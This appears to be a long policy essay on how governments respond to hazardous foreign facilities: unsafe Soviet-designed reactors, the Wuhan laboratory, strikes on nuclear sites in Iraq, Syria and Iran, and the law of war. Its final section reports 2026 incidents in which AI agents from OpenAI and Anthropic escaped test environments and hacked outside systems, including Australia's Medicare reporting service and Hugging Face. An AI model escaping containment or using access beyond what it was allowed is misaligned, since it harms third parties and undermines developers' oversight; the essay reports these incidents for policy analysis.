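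China had much less to lose by being open in 2004 because the harm was small. Admitting fault for nine cases caused some embarrassment, and a few officials lost their jobs. Admitting fault for a pandemic could bring demands for trillions of dollars, since WHO's report puts the economic losses at $11 trillion to $16 trillion or more. The cause was also easier to establish in 2004, because the first patients worked in laboratories that held the virus, and infection from an animal would have been an odd coincidence.

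China had the same one-party government in 2004, so its political system cannot explain the difference by itself. Its relations with the United States had worsened by 2020, when the two countries were in a trade dispute and each blamed the other for the pandemic. This rivalry probably made China less willing to share records and American officials readier to accuse it. But the outbreak was also much larger than in 2004, so the effects of rivalry and scale are hard to separate. The comparison still suggests that a government is most likely to be open about an accident while the damage is small.

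### Rules without inspectors

No government proposed using force against the Wuhan institute. The virus had already spread around the world, so destroying the laboratory could not have contained it and might have released other pathogens. Even American officials who were sure of a leak called for inquiries, compensation and an end to funding.

Laboratories have also had nothing like the Nuclear Safety Account or the offer of European Union membership. The states that ran unsafe reactors were short of money, while China could pay for its own laboratories. The Wuhan institute lacked experienced staff in 2018, and training people would have cost far less than upgrading a reactor. But no international fund existed for that, and the governments worried about the laboratory had no larger reward to offer China for opening it to inspection.

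International rules on laboratory safety are weaker than the rules on reactor safety, which are themselves mostly voluntary. WHO publishes a biosafety manual, but countries decide whether to follow it, and WHO cannot inspect a laboratory without permission. The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks, require a government to report any event that may become an international emergency, and to do so within 24 hours of assessing it. They give other countries no right to check a laboratory beforehand, just as the notification treaty adopted after Chernobyl gives them no right to check a reactor. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025 asks governments to reduce laboratory risks but gives WHO no power to make them do so.

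Smallpox is the exception to the lack of international inspection. Since the disease was eradicated, WHO has authorised only two laboratories to keep the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO inspects both regularly and publishes the reports. The two rivals accept inspection partly because each wants to be sure that the other's stock is secure. No such arrangement covers coronaviruses, which many countries study and which can be collected in the wild.

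## Nuclear sites that were attacked

No government is publicly known to have bombed a foreign nuclear site to prevent an accident there. States have attacked such sites in several wars and a few peacetime raids, either because they feared the owner would build a bomb or because they were fighting the owner over something else. Fear of contamination still affected what they bombed and when, mostly by leading them to avoid reactors that were already running.

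Bombing a reactor that has never run releases little radioactivity, because fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. The iodine, caesium and other radioactive substances that spread from Chernobyl build up once a reactor is running. An attacker who waits until then risks causing the kind of disaster that neighbours of an unsafe reactor fear.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. The Israeli government said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make atomic bombs to drop on Israel. It also said that no Israeli government could have decided to bomb the reactor once it was running, because the radioactivity would have spread over Baghdad and harmed innocent people. It had chosen a Sunday in the hope that the foreign technicians would be away. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers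 and a French technician.

This explanation suited the government, which faced an election three weeks later and had to justify acting so suddenly. Israel also had a military reason to strike early, since a running reactor could have begun to produce plutonium. But Israel treated the start-up as a deadline, and an attacker that didn't care about fallout could have struck later. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

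In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria near the Euphrates, and said nothing publicly. American intelligence officials announced the following April that Syria had been secretly building a reactor there with North Korean help. They said it was suited to making plutonium for weapons and had been nearly ready to run. Syria denied this, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. When Israel acknowledged the strike in 2018, it described the reactor as an emerging threat to the country's existence. Israeli leaders had wanted to act before it started, partly because bombing a running reactor could have contaminated the Euphrates, which Iraq also depends on for water.

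### Iran's weapons-related sites

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, saying that Iran was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the level used in bombs. On 22 June the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and uranium facilities at Isfahan. Nuclear News' *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026) quotes the American vice president, J. D. Vance, calling the strikes "very narrowly tailored" to destroying Fordow and, more broadly, dismantling an alleged weapons programme. Neither Israel nor the United States gave the safety of the plants as a reason for attacking.

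Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that Israel's strikes had left radioactive and chemical contamination inside the Natanz plant, but that radiation outside remained normal (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*). The main danger was chemical poisoning, because the gas that enrichment plants use can break down into toxic compounds. Israel was evidently willing to contaminate the inside of an enrichment plant, where the harm would mostly stay close to the building.

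Israel also bombed the unfinished Khondab research reactor, which contained no nuclear material. Neither attacker struck the Bushehr power station or the working research reactor in Tehran. Grossi warned that damage to the Tehran reactor could endanger large parts of the city. Fear of fallout could explain why the attackers spared these two reactors, but they also had less military reason to hit them. Khondab could have become a source of plutonium, whereas Bushehr ran on fuel that Russia supplied and was due to take back after use.

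The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. One aim was to ensure that Iran never acquired a nuclear weapon, according to a White House statement of 1 April quoted by Nuclear News. On 27 March attacks put the heavy water plant at Khondab out of action and hit a plant at Ardakan that makes uranium concentrate. The heavy water plant held no declared nuclear material, and Iran reported no rise in radiation outside Ardakan. *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant construction site* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that in July Iran accused the United States of bombing the site. If that is right, the United States attacked a power station that had no working reactor to release fallout.

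### Bushehr before the attacks

Of the sites attacked, Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, most resembles the reactors that Western donors tried to repair or close. It is a working power station, and its neighbours had worried for years that it would fail. A West German company began building it in the 1970s and left after the 1979 revolution. Iraq bombed the unfinished buildings several times during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Russia later installed one of its own VVER-1000 reactors in the plant, which was designed for German equipment, and the reactor has supplied electricity since 2011.

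Some of the people most exposed to an accident there live outside Iran. The capitals of Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar are much closer than Tehran, which is about 770 kilometres away. All three countries get most of their drinking water from desalinated Gulf seawater.

After a magnitude 6.3 earthquake near Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant in April 2013, the six Arab states of the Gulf Cooperation Council held an emergency meeting in Riyadh. They asked the IAEA to send a technical team to look for damage, according to Arab News' *GCC alert over radiation fears* (2013). They had already urged Iran to meet international safety standards and join the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty whose members review one another's reports on their power stations. Gulf News' *Gulf countries meet over Iran radiation fears* reported that Iran was then the only country outside the convention with a working nuclear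 power station. Iranian officials replied that the plant was undamaged and could withstand much stronger earthquakes. The Gulf states also worked with the IAEA on a regional emergency plan.

This pressure was mild, and the Gulf states had few ways to increase it. Russia had supplied the reactor, its fuel and many of the people who ran it, so Iran did not need the kind of help that had opened Bulgarian and Lithuanian plants to foreign engineers.

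At least one of the same Gulf governments privately asked for an attack on Iran because of its suspected weapons work. In an American diplomatic cable from April 2008, which WikiLeaks later published, the Saudi ambassador in Washington recalled his king's frequent appeals to the United States to attack Iran and end its nuclear weapons programme. The public record contains no comparable appeal to bomb Bushehr because it was unsafe. The group responded to the risk of an accident there by asking for inspectors.

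By 2025 Gulf governments were publicly warning against an attack on any of Iran's nuclear facilities. In March, Qatar's prime minister said that his country had simulated an attack on the plants along Iran's coast. The sea would have been "entirely contaminated", and Qatar would have run out of water in three days, according to The New Arab's *Attack on Iran nuclear plant would leave Gulf without water* (2025). Qatar had since built reservoirs, but the prime minister thought the danger remained. In June, during the Israeli strikes, Gulf ambassadors warned Grossi of "dangerous repercussions" if anyone targeted nuclear facilities, Arab News reported. Gulf governments also opposed a war because they feared Iranian retaliation and lost oil exports.

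Some people who wanted Iran's Bushehr plant destroyed accepted that loading it with fuel would change the case for an attack. In August 2010, days before Russian engineers began loading the reactor, the former American diplomat John Bolton said Israel had about a week to bomb it, because a later attack would spread radiation, but Israel did not attack.

### Strikes around the plant in 2026

Grossi told the Security Council in June 2025 that a direct hit on Bushehr could release a very large amount of radioactivity. Cutting the only two power lines that supplied the plant could be almost as bad, because the core might melt without electricity for cooling. In the worst case, people up to several hundred kilometres away might have to evacuate, shelter or take iodine. An Israeli military official said on 19 June that Israel had attacked the plant, but the military soon withdrew the statement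 as a mistake.

The following year the fighting came much closer. In mid-March 2026 a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. On 4 April a fragment killed one of the plant's guards and shockwaves affected a building on the site, UN Geneva (2026) reported. The IAEA then found from satellite images that one strike had landed 75 metres from the site's perimeter, according to Reuters (2026). Rosatom evacuated another 198 staff that weekend, Rudaw reported. The evacuation weakened another safeguard, since a damaged reactor needs experienced operators.

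Truthout's *IAEA Sounds Alarm on US-Israeli Strike Near Iran Nuclear Plant* reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed Israel and the United States and warned that fallout would end life in the Gulf capitals, not in Tehran. Several Gulf states hosted American forces, so Araghchi probably hoped these states would press Washington to stop.

The strikes paused after a June memorandum between Iran and the United States and resumed about three weeks later. An Iranian official said in July that the United States had hit the plant's perimeter, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran official says US strike targeted perimeter of nuclear plant* (2026). Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026) reported that Grossi said the IAEA had seen strikes only near the plant. A week later, Press TV's *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026) rejected an Al Jazeera report of damage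 to the plant itself.

The United States and Israel could have destroyed the reactor, so its survival through months of war suggests they chose to spare it. But they, or whoever fired the projectiles, accepted a real risk of an accident by attacking targets close to it, so the restraint seems to have covered only the reactor.

The war also damaged the Gulf's other nuclear power station, Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. On 17 May a drone strike started a fire there and cut outside power to one reactor, which relied on diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). Emirati officials said the drones came from Iraq, which pointed to militias allied with Iran, but nobody has independently verified who launched them.

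Concern about the safety of Bushehr itself continued after these attacks. When another delegation raised it at the IAEA's board in September 2026, Iran invited all the states around the Gulf to visit the plant and hear about its safety, according to *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna. A visit and briefing would offer less than the technical inspection the Gulf states wanted in 2013. IAEA inspectors had returned in June for a routine inspection, but such inspections check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons, not whether the reactor is safe.

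### Metsamor and Zaporizhzhia

Bushehr's neighbours wanted to avoid a release of radiation, but governments have also threatened to cause one. In July 2020, during border clashes between Armenia and Azerbaijan, a spokesman for Azerbaijan's defence ministry said that its missiles could hit Metsamor, Armenia's old Soviet-designed power station, with catastrophic results for Armenia. The spokesman was responding to suggestions in Armenia of an attack on Azerbaijan's Mingachevir dam. The plant's poor safety made this threat of retaliation more frightening but no more justified. Azerbaijan did not strike Metsamor during the full war that the two countries fought that autumn.

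Russia has shown much less caution at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Its troops fought their way into the site in March 2022, and shelling set a training building on fire. Russia wanted to hold the plant, so neither of the two fears that might lead a state to bomb a reactor explains its attack. Russia and Ukraine have since accused each other of shelling the plant.

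All six reactors at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant have stopped generating electricity, but their fuel still gives off heat, and the pumps that cool it need power. Ten power lines supplied the plant before the war. By June 2025 only one remained, the IAEA reported, and the plant was drawing cooling water from 11 wells because the Kakhovka dam downstream had been destroyed two years earlier. In June 2026 the plant again depended on a single backup line, according to Bellona's *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge* (2026). The fuel has cooled a good deal since 2022, so operators would now have more time to restore power before it overheated. Foreign governments have responded mainly through the IAEA, which has kept experts at the plant since September 2022.

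### Which programmes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) examines the conditions that usually lead one state to attack another's nuclear programme. It collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state made such an attack or seriously considered one, and compares pairs of countries year by year to find what distinguished these cases from the many years in which nothing happened. Including attacks that were only considered gave the study more cases and separated governments that drew back at the last moment from those that never thought of attacking.

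States were more likely to attack nuclear sites, or seriously consider it, when they had fought violently with the target state before, when its government was highly autocratic, or when the two states' foreign policy interests were far apart. Fuhrmann and Kreps interpreted all three conditions as signs that the attacker felt threatened by the other state acquiring nuclear weapons. They also found that states were willing to accept serious consequences when they felt threatened enough.

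They studied the fear of nuclear weapons, so their data cannot show how governments respond to unsafe reactors. But their results suggest another reason why nobody bombed the high-risk reactors. Austria and Slovakia had not recently been at war with each other, and both were democracies by the time Slovakia agreed to close Bohunice, so an attack would have been very unlikely whatever Austria feared. The Soviet Union in 1986 was autocratic and hostile to the West, but it had possessed nuclear weapons for decades, so an attack could no longer have stopped it from acquiring them. The Gulf states and Iran are a better test of how the two fears differ, because the same governments feared both unsafe reactors and nuclear weapons in Iran.

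### What the law forbids

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, dams and dykes, even when they are legitimate military targets, if an attack may release "dangerous forces" and cause severe civilian losses. The rule also covers other military targets at or near these sites, which makes it relevant to the strikes around Bushehr.

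A nuclear power station loses this protection only if its electricity gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Even then, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release. Military targets nearby lose their protection under a similar test. The article also forbids attacks in reprisal, which would rule out the kind of retaliation Azerbaijan threatened. None of the exceptions covers a badly run station, so a state that bombed one in wartime to prevent a meltdown could not rely on them.

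Article 56 does not cover research reactors or enrichment plants, and an unfinished power station normally contains nothing dangerous to release. The article would therefore not have protected Osirak or Natanz, though other rules on the use of force still applied to those attacks.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so Article 56 does not bind the three main parties to the fighting around Bushehr. Azerbaijan has not joined either. All four states must still follow the customary laws of war, which prohibit attacks on civilian objects and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Article 56 is stricter, and the United States does not accept that it applies to its forces.

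Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility. The IAEA's General Conference has passed resolutions against such attacks, but it cannot enforce them. The Security Council condemned the Barakah strike as a "flagrant violation of international law". But Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, complained that the Council had behaved as if the strikes on Iran had not happened.

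India and Pakistan have not joined the protocol, but in 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. India had considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant earlier that decade. Their agreement is broader than the protocol, covering enrichment plants and research reactors as well as power stations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites it protects.

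## Why the response was aid and pressure

Israel bombed Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran's enrichment plants because it feared nuclear weapons, and the United States joined the attack on Iran for the same reason. Governments that mainly feared an accident used money, inspections, complaints and boycotts. The table below lists the main cases and adds Juragua, a Soviet-designed power station that Cuba never finished, and Cattenom, a French station near the border with Luxembourg.

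| Operating state and site | Exposed state | What it feared | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, RBMKs after 1986 | Most of Europe | Another Chernobyl | Offers of help, a notification treaty | Soviet engineers modified the reactors |
| Russia, high-risk reactors | Norway and the rest of Europe | Accident | Aid with weak conditions | Repairs and longer operation |
| Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania, high-risk reactors | Austria, Sweden and other EU states | Accident | Aid, then closure as a condition of EU membership | All eight reactors closed by the end of 2009 |
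| Ukraine, Chernobyl | Most of Europe | Accident | Grants, promised loans, pressure | Closed in 2000 |
| Armenia, Metsamor | Turkey, Georgia, Azerbaijan | Accident, especially in an earthquake | Some aid, an EU offer of €100 million | Still running |
| Belarus, Astravets | Lithuania | Accident near Vilnius | Legal complaints, a power boycott | Two reactors running, a third planned |
| Cuba, Juragua | United States | Accident, and possibly weapons | Threats, pressure on Russia | Never finished |
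| France, Cattenom | Luxembourg | Accident | Offer of money | Still running |
| Iran, Bushehr | Arab Gulf states | Accident, especially in an earthquake | Requests for inspectors | Still running |
| China, Wuhan Institute of Virology | Every other state | Leak | French help, then American funding cuts | China withheld its records |
| Soviet Union, Compound 19 | None directly | Weapons work | Accusations | Denial until 1992 |
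| Ukraine, laboratories with American funding | Russia, by its own account | Weapons work | Accusations, later used to justify an invasion | No sign of a weapons programme |
| Iraq, Osirak; Syria, al-Kibar | Israel | Nuclear weapons | Air strikes | Both reactors destroyed |
| Iran, enrichment plants | Israel and the United States | Nuclear weapons | Air strikes | Plants damaged, then a second war |

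Several explanations fit some of these cases. One way to test an explanation is to find a case where the supposed cause was missing and see whether the response was harsher. If it was not, this suggests that governments did not need that reason to hold back, but the reason may still have mattered in other cases, because a government can have several reasons at once.

### The danger of the strike itself

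Bombing a working reactor could cause the radioactive release that the attacker wants to prevent. The Gulf states had the most to lose from such a release at Iran's Bushehr plant, because more than 18 million people in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates depend on desalinated water, according to The Times of Israel's *Attack on Iran's atomic sites would contaminate Gulf water supply*. Their governments had good reason to fear an attack on the plant more than the plant itself.

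Attacking a reactor can also endanger the attacker's own population. In July 2020, two days after losing a general in border fighting, Azerbaijan threatened a missile strike on Armenia's Metsamor nuclear plant (Sanamyan, *Azerbaijan Threatens Missile Strike On Armenia's Nuclear Power Plant*). Armenia's foreign minister replied that the Azerbaijanis were threatening their own people (*Azeri threat to strike nuke plant*, 2020).

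But fear of a release cannot explain restraint toward an unfinished reactor, which holds no fuel. Austria objected to the Slovak reactors at Mochovce for years before any fuel was loaded in 1998. It could have bombed them in that time without spreading fallout, but it only threatened to veto Slovakia's membership of the European Union. Lithuania had almost seven years between the start of construction at Astravets and the arrival of fuel in the first reactor, and spent them on legal complaints and trade measures.

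Knowing what a damaged reactor can do does not always prevent the use of force. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion contaminated more than 60,000 square miles of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, according to GAO, so Russia knew the danger better than most countries. Its troops still seized the Chernobyl site in 2022 and fought their way into Zaporizhzhia. CEPA's *The Kremlin Plays Russian Roulette with Nuclear Plants* reports that the historian Serhii Plokhy regards this as high-risk roulette. After the drone attack on the Barakah power station in the Emirates in May 2026, the head of the IAEA called such attacks "taboo", according to Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*.

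Those attackers wanted territory or military advantage, and accepted some risk of a release to get it. A government that wants only to prevent a release has much less reason to take that risk. This remains a strong explanation for reactors that are already running.

### Nuclear weapons and allies

Nuclear deterrence may explain why nobody used force against the Soviet Union, Russia or China. It may also have protected Belarus, which has a military alliance with Russia. But it cannot explain restraint towards Bulgaria, which no nuclear power was committed to defending during the 1995 quarrel over restarting Kozloduy 1. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had dissolved in 1991, and Bulgaria joined NATO only in 2004. Slovakia and Lithuania also lacked such a commitment throughout the 1990s.

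The G7 used much the same mixture of money and pressure on Ukraine over Chernobyl before and after the last Soviet nuclear warheads left the country in 1996. The warheads were still there when the G7 made its first offer in 1994, although Moscow controlled their use. The Chernobyl accident had influenced Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons, according to *Atoms for Peace and Atoms for War in Ukraine's Nuclear History*.

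Even in 1986, when deterrence was at its strongest, the published American records show officials debating how harshly to criticise Moscow, but show no one proposing force and then rejecting it for fear of retaliation. Deterrence may have ruled out the idea before anyone raised it, or an accident may never have seemed a reason for war.

### Cuba's unfinished reactors

Most of the usual reasons for restraint were missing at Juragua. Cuba began building two reactors there in the 1980s and stopped in 1992, when it could no longer pay for them. The reactors contained no fuel, Cuba had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union no longer existed to protect it.

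In April 1993 President Bill Clinton said the United States opposed Cuba's Juragua nuclear plant because it doubted that Cuba could run the plant safely and because Cuba had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Counsel Stack's *Withholding of foreign assistance from countries supporting Juragua nuclear plant in Cuba* reproduces the law that records this statement. Three years later Congress urged the president to make clear to Cuba that completing and operating any nuclear power plant "will be considered an act of aggression" and would meet with "an appropriate response". The passage, still in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lists the health and safety of the American people among the things the response should protect.

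No exposed state in the other cases came so close to threatening force over a reactor's safety. The threat was still weak, because Congress was expressing an opinion that did not bind the president, and it did not say what the response would be. The same sentence applied equally to any Cuban attempt to use mass migration as a political weapon, which suggests that Congress was angry with Fidel Castro's government in general. Fear of weapons also played some part.

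The United States was paying for reactor repairs in Russia but had no such programme in Cuba. Congress warned former Soviet states that they could lose American aid if they resumed work on the Cuban plant. The reactors were of a familiar Soviet type, so the different treatment probably had more to do with hostility towards Cuba than with engineering. Cuba and Russia abandoned the project in 2000, so we do not know what Washington would have done if they had finished it.

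### Shared interests and known repairs

An accident usually harms the operating state's own people first and worst, so its government also wants to avoid one. This is a large part of why foreign engineers could work inside Soviet-designed plants. Israel could not have made a similar arrangement with Iraq, because the bomb it feared would have been useful to the Iraqi government. But in every case where other states feared an accident, the operating state had this interest in safety, so those cases can't show what happens without it.

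The countries involved all had an interest in safety, but they did not give it the same weight. In 1999 Chernobyl's director told GAO that the plant should stay open, citing the thousands of jobs that would be lost. The assistant chief engineer preferred repairing the old plant to building new reactors, and said that worries about early closure were affecting the staff's attitude to safety. If so, pressure to close the plant made it slightly more dangerous while it was still running. Governments that welcomed repairs also often refused outside checks. Belarus has at least as much to lose from an accident at Astravets as Lithuania, and China had every reason to prevent a leak at Wuhan, but neither has given its critics the information they want.

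Aid also seems natural when donors know how to fix the problem, and Western engineers knew how to fireproof a power station, train its operators and write emergency instructions. But Soviet engineers themselves made the most important changes to the RBMKs, and Slovakia could buy the Western expertise it needed. At Bohunice, the plant's managers designed a major upgrade with the German company Siemens, including new steam valves and emergency pumps to keep removing heat from the reactor after a fire or power cut. Nuclear Engineering International reported that national sources paid for all of it.

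The Wuhan institute's shortage of trained staff was simpler to fix, but the institute received no extra American help. Knowing how to fix a problem made aid possible, but governments did not always offer it.

### Leverage and contracts

In the 1990s Western governments dealt with states that were short of money and, in several cases, eager to join Western institutions. This explains why those states accepted so much aid and why three of them closed their reactors. It does not explain the lack of force, because the states at risk also refrained from force when they had little leverage. The Soviet Union in 1986, Belarus with its Russian loan and China with its own money could all turn down Western offers, and they faced only criticism, boycotts or funding cuts.

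Luxembourg had even less leverage over France. In April 2016 it offered to help pay for a non-nuclear cross-border project at Cattenom, hoping to get the old nuclear plant there closed (*Luxembourg offers cash to help close ageing French nuke plant* (2016)). France is rich and wanted the plant, so it had little reason to accept and kept the plant running. Local business leaders now want two more reactors there (Luxtoday, *Cattenom wants two more reactors*).

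Exposed states that had some leverage could still use it badly. Van Oudenaren thought the West handled Armenia and Ukraine worst, demanding early closure of reactors without offering enough to obtain it and doing little in the meantime to reduce the risk of an accident. GAO's figures support this better for Armenia, which had been allotted $32 million by late 1999, than for Ukraine, which had been allotted $629 million. But Van Oudenaren was writing about the most dangerous plants, and part of Ukraine's money went to others, such as Khmelnytskyy.

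Western companies also profited from the work. Siemens, the French company Framatome, and British, Swedish and German firms had contracts at Soviet-designed plants. The US Department of Energy spent 65 per cent of its programme's money on materials and subcontracts, some of them with foreign firms. Darst thought donors' economic interests influenced who did the work and what it involved.

Contracts are a less convincing explanation for why states gave aid at all. Norway had no nuclear power stations and little to sell, but it gave $14 million, more than twice as much as Belgium, which had a large nuclear industry. Norway's likelier reason was that the Kola reactors were near its border. Austria fits the commercial explanation better. It also had no nuclear industry, and it gave less than $1 million apart from its share of the EU's money, even though it was the most persistent critic of Slovakia's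 reactors. But Austria's opposition to nuclear power could equally explain its reluctance to pay for repairs.

### The expected cost of each choice

The small chance of a serious accident in any one year may explain more of the restraint than any other reason. This explanation applies to both working and unfinished reactors, whether or not the state that had them also had nuclear allies. Its importance is easiest to see by comparing expected losses, meaning the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

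Suppose a reactor will run for T more years, with a chance p each year of an accident that would do damage D to the exposed state. Aid costs A and removes a share r of that risk. A strike removes a share s of it, but adds a loss W from any war that follows and an expected loss q·R, where q is the chance that the strike itself causes a release and R is the damage from that release.

| Choice | Expected cost | Illustrative result |
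|---|---|---|
| Waiting | T·p·D | $1.5 billion |
| Aid | A + (1 − r)·T·p·D | $0.95 billion |
| Strike | W + q·R + (1 − s)·T·p·D | $50 billion, plus W |

The results are for a hypothetical reactor. They assume p = 0.001, T = 15, D and R are both $100 billion, A = $0.2 billion, r and q are both 0.5, and s = 1, which means the strike completely ends the original danger. Even then, and even if no war follows, the strike costs more than fifty times as much as aid.

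Some of these numbers have a basis in the record. Nuclear Engineering International's *New life of Novovoronezh 3* reports that a 1993 assessment of the reactor, an early Russian VVER-440, put the yearly chance of core damage at between 1.8 and 4.5 in 1,000. Not every damaged core causes a large release, so one in 1,000 is a reasonable figure for a disaster that crosses borders. After upgrades, the Russian operator's estimate was about 3.4 in 100,000. Taken literally, this would mean the work had removed at least 98 per cent of the risk, but American specialists distrusted such figures, so 50 per cent is a more cautious assumption. The assumed price of aid is higher than the $132 million allotted to all of Bulgaria by late 1999.

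Reasonable changes to the numbers do not make a strike the better choice. If p were 4.5 in 1,000, waiting would cost $6.75 billion, still far less than $50 billion. With the original figures and no war, a strike would be cheaper than aid only if its chance of causing a release were below 1 per cent.

The advantage of aid over waiting is less certain. Aid needs to remove only about 13 per cent of the risk to be worth its cost. But on these figures, the gain disappears if aid keeps the reactor running for more than 26 years instead of 15.

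For a reactor without fuel, q is close to zero and the downside of a strike depends almost entirely on W. Bombing Mochovce would have wrecked Austria's relations with the rest of the European Union over a modest risk. Israel faced much milder consequences for bombing Osirak, because Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate. By this reckoning, states are most tempted to strike an unfinished reactor that belongs to a weak enemy. Juragua fits that description too, which may be why it provoked the most threatening language.

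No official is known to have made this calculation. It ignores the law and deaths in the operating state. Counting those deaths would make a strike on a working reactor look even worse. The calculation also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain small loss, although a government may fear the huge loss far more.

### Accidents that states expected to survive

The calculation works only if the exposed state can put some limit on the damage, D, as most of the governments in these cases could. They feared cancers, contaminated farmland, enormous bills or the evacuation of a city. Lithuania bought iodine tablets because it expected to go on governing after an accident at Astravets.

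Luxembourg came closest to an exception. Its prime minister, Xavier Bettel, said in 2016 that an accident at Cattenom could "wipe the duchy off the map". But Luxembourg could not have attacked France, a nuclear-armed ally with about a hundred times its population, so its offer of money is weak evidence of how a stronger state would respond to the same fear. Qatar's 2025 warning about the Gulf's water was just as dire, but it concerned an attack on Iran's nuclear sites. When the Gulf states feared an ordinary accident at Bushehr, they had only asked for inspectors.

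No state in these cases both believed an accident would destroy it and had the means to stop the danger by force. The governments that responded with aid and pressure expected to survive the accidents they feared.

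## How governments reacted to AI incidents abroad in 2026

The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Developers usually test new agents in closed environments to keep mistakes from doing harm elsewhere. These incidents were at most brief losses of control, and the known damage was tiny compared with that of Chernobyl or a pandemic. But some of the systems the agents entered were foreign, so other governments had to decide how to respond.

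In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been exposed (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Hugging Face is based in New York, but its founders are French and developers all over the world use it.

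In 1986 Swedish scientists could tell within hours that the fallout came from a reactor. The source of a computer break-in is harder to identify, because a runaway AI test may leave much the same traces as a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Often only the developer can say whether its test was responsible, so an affected state depends on the developer's honesty more than Sweden depended on Moscow's.

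### The European Commission's questions

The European Union dealt directly with the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

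The Commission could ask with some authority because on 2 August it had gained new powers under the EU's AI Act over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No state exposed to a foreign reactor had this kind of power over it. Lithuania could refuse to buy electricity from Astravets but could not fine the plant's operator. The Commission's leverage is closer to what the EU had over countries that wanted to join, since American companies want to sell in Europe and the Commission can restrict a model's access to that market if it finds this necessary.

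The agents escaped during testing, however, and some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although it does cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to test their agents in closed environments, but the agents acted on real systems. The text does not clearly settle whether that counts as a research accident or an unplanned real-world test. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can examine a finished product but not the work during which the known accidents happened. It could still ask for information, and a company with a large European business has reason to answer even if it doubts that the law requires it to.

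### The American proposal

China had less to bargain with, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services there. It had to deal with the American government, with which it had not held an official dialogue on AI since May 2024.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and accounts differ on what he and President Xi Jinping agreed there. Xiao writes that they agreed to start a dialogue between governments (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Lim and Kok report that the leaders discussed the idea but did not formalise it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that neither government's published account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology (*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). Any agreement in May was therefore probably only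 spoken.

On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," Bessent told reporters, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

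The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although these were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the official Chinese account listed AI among the subjects discussed but did not mention the proposal. Western governments had offered Bulgaria and Ukraine money to close reactors. Washington offered China only the same kind of information in return, but it also asked for much less than a closure.

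In the reactor cases, the states at risk usually asked for early warning. In 2026 the United States asked for it, even though models from OpenAI, a US company, were behind both the Hugging Face and the Medicare incidents. Washington may have done so because it worried more about what Chinese laboratories were not disclosing. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

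### Two versions of one agreement

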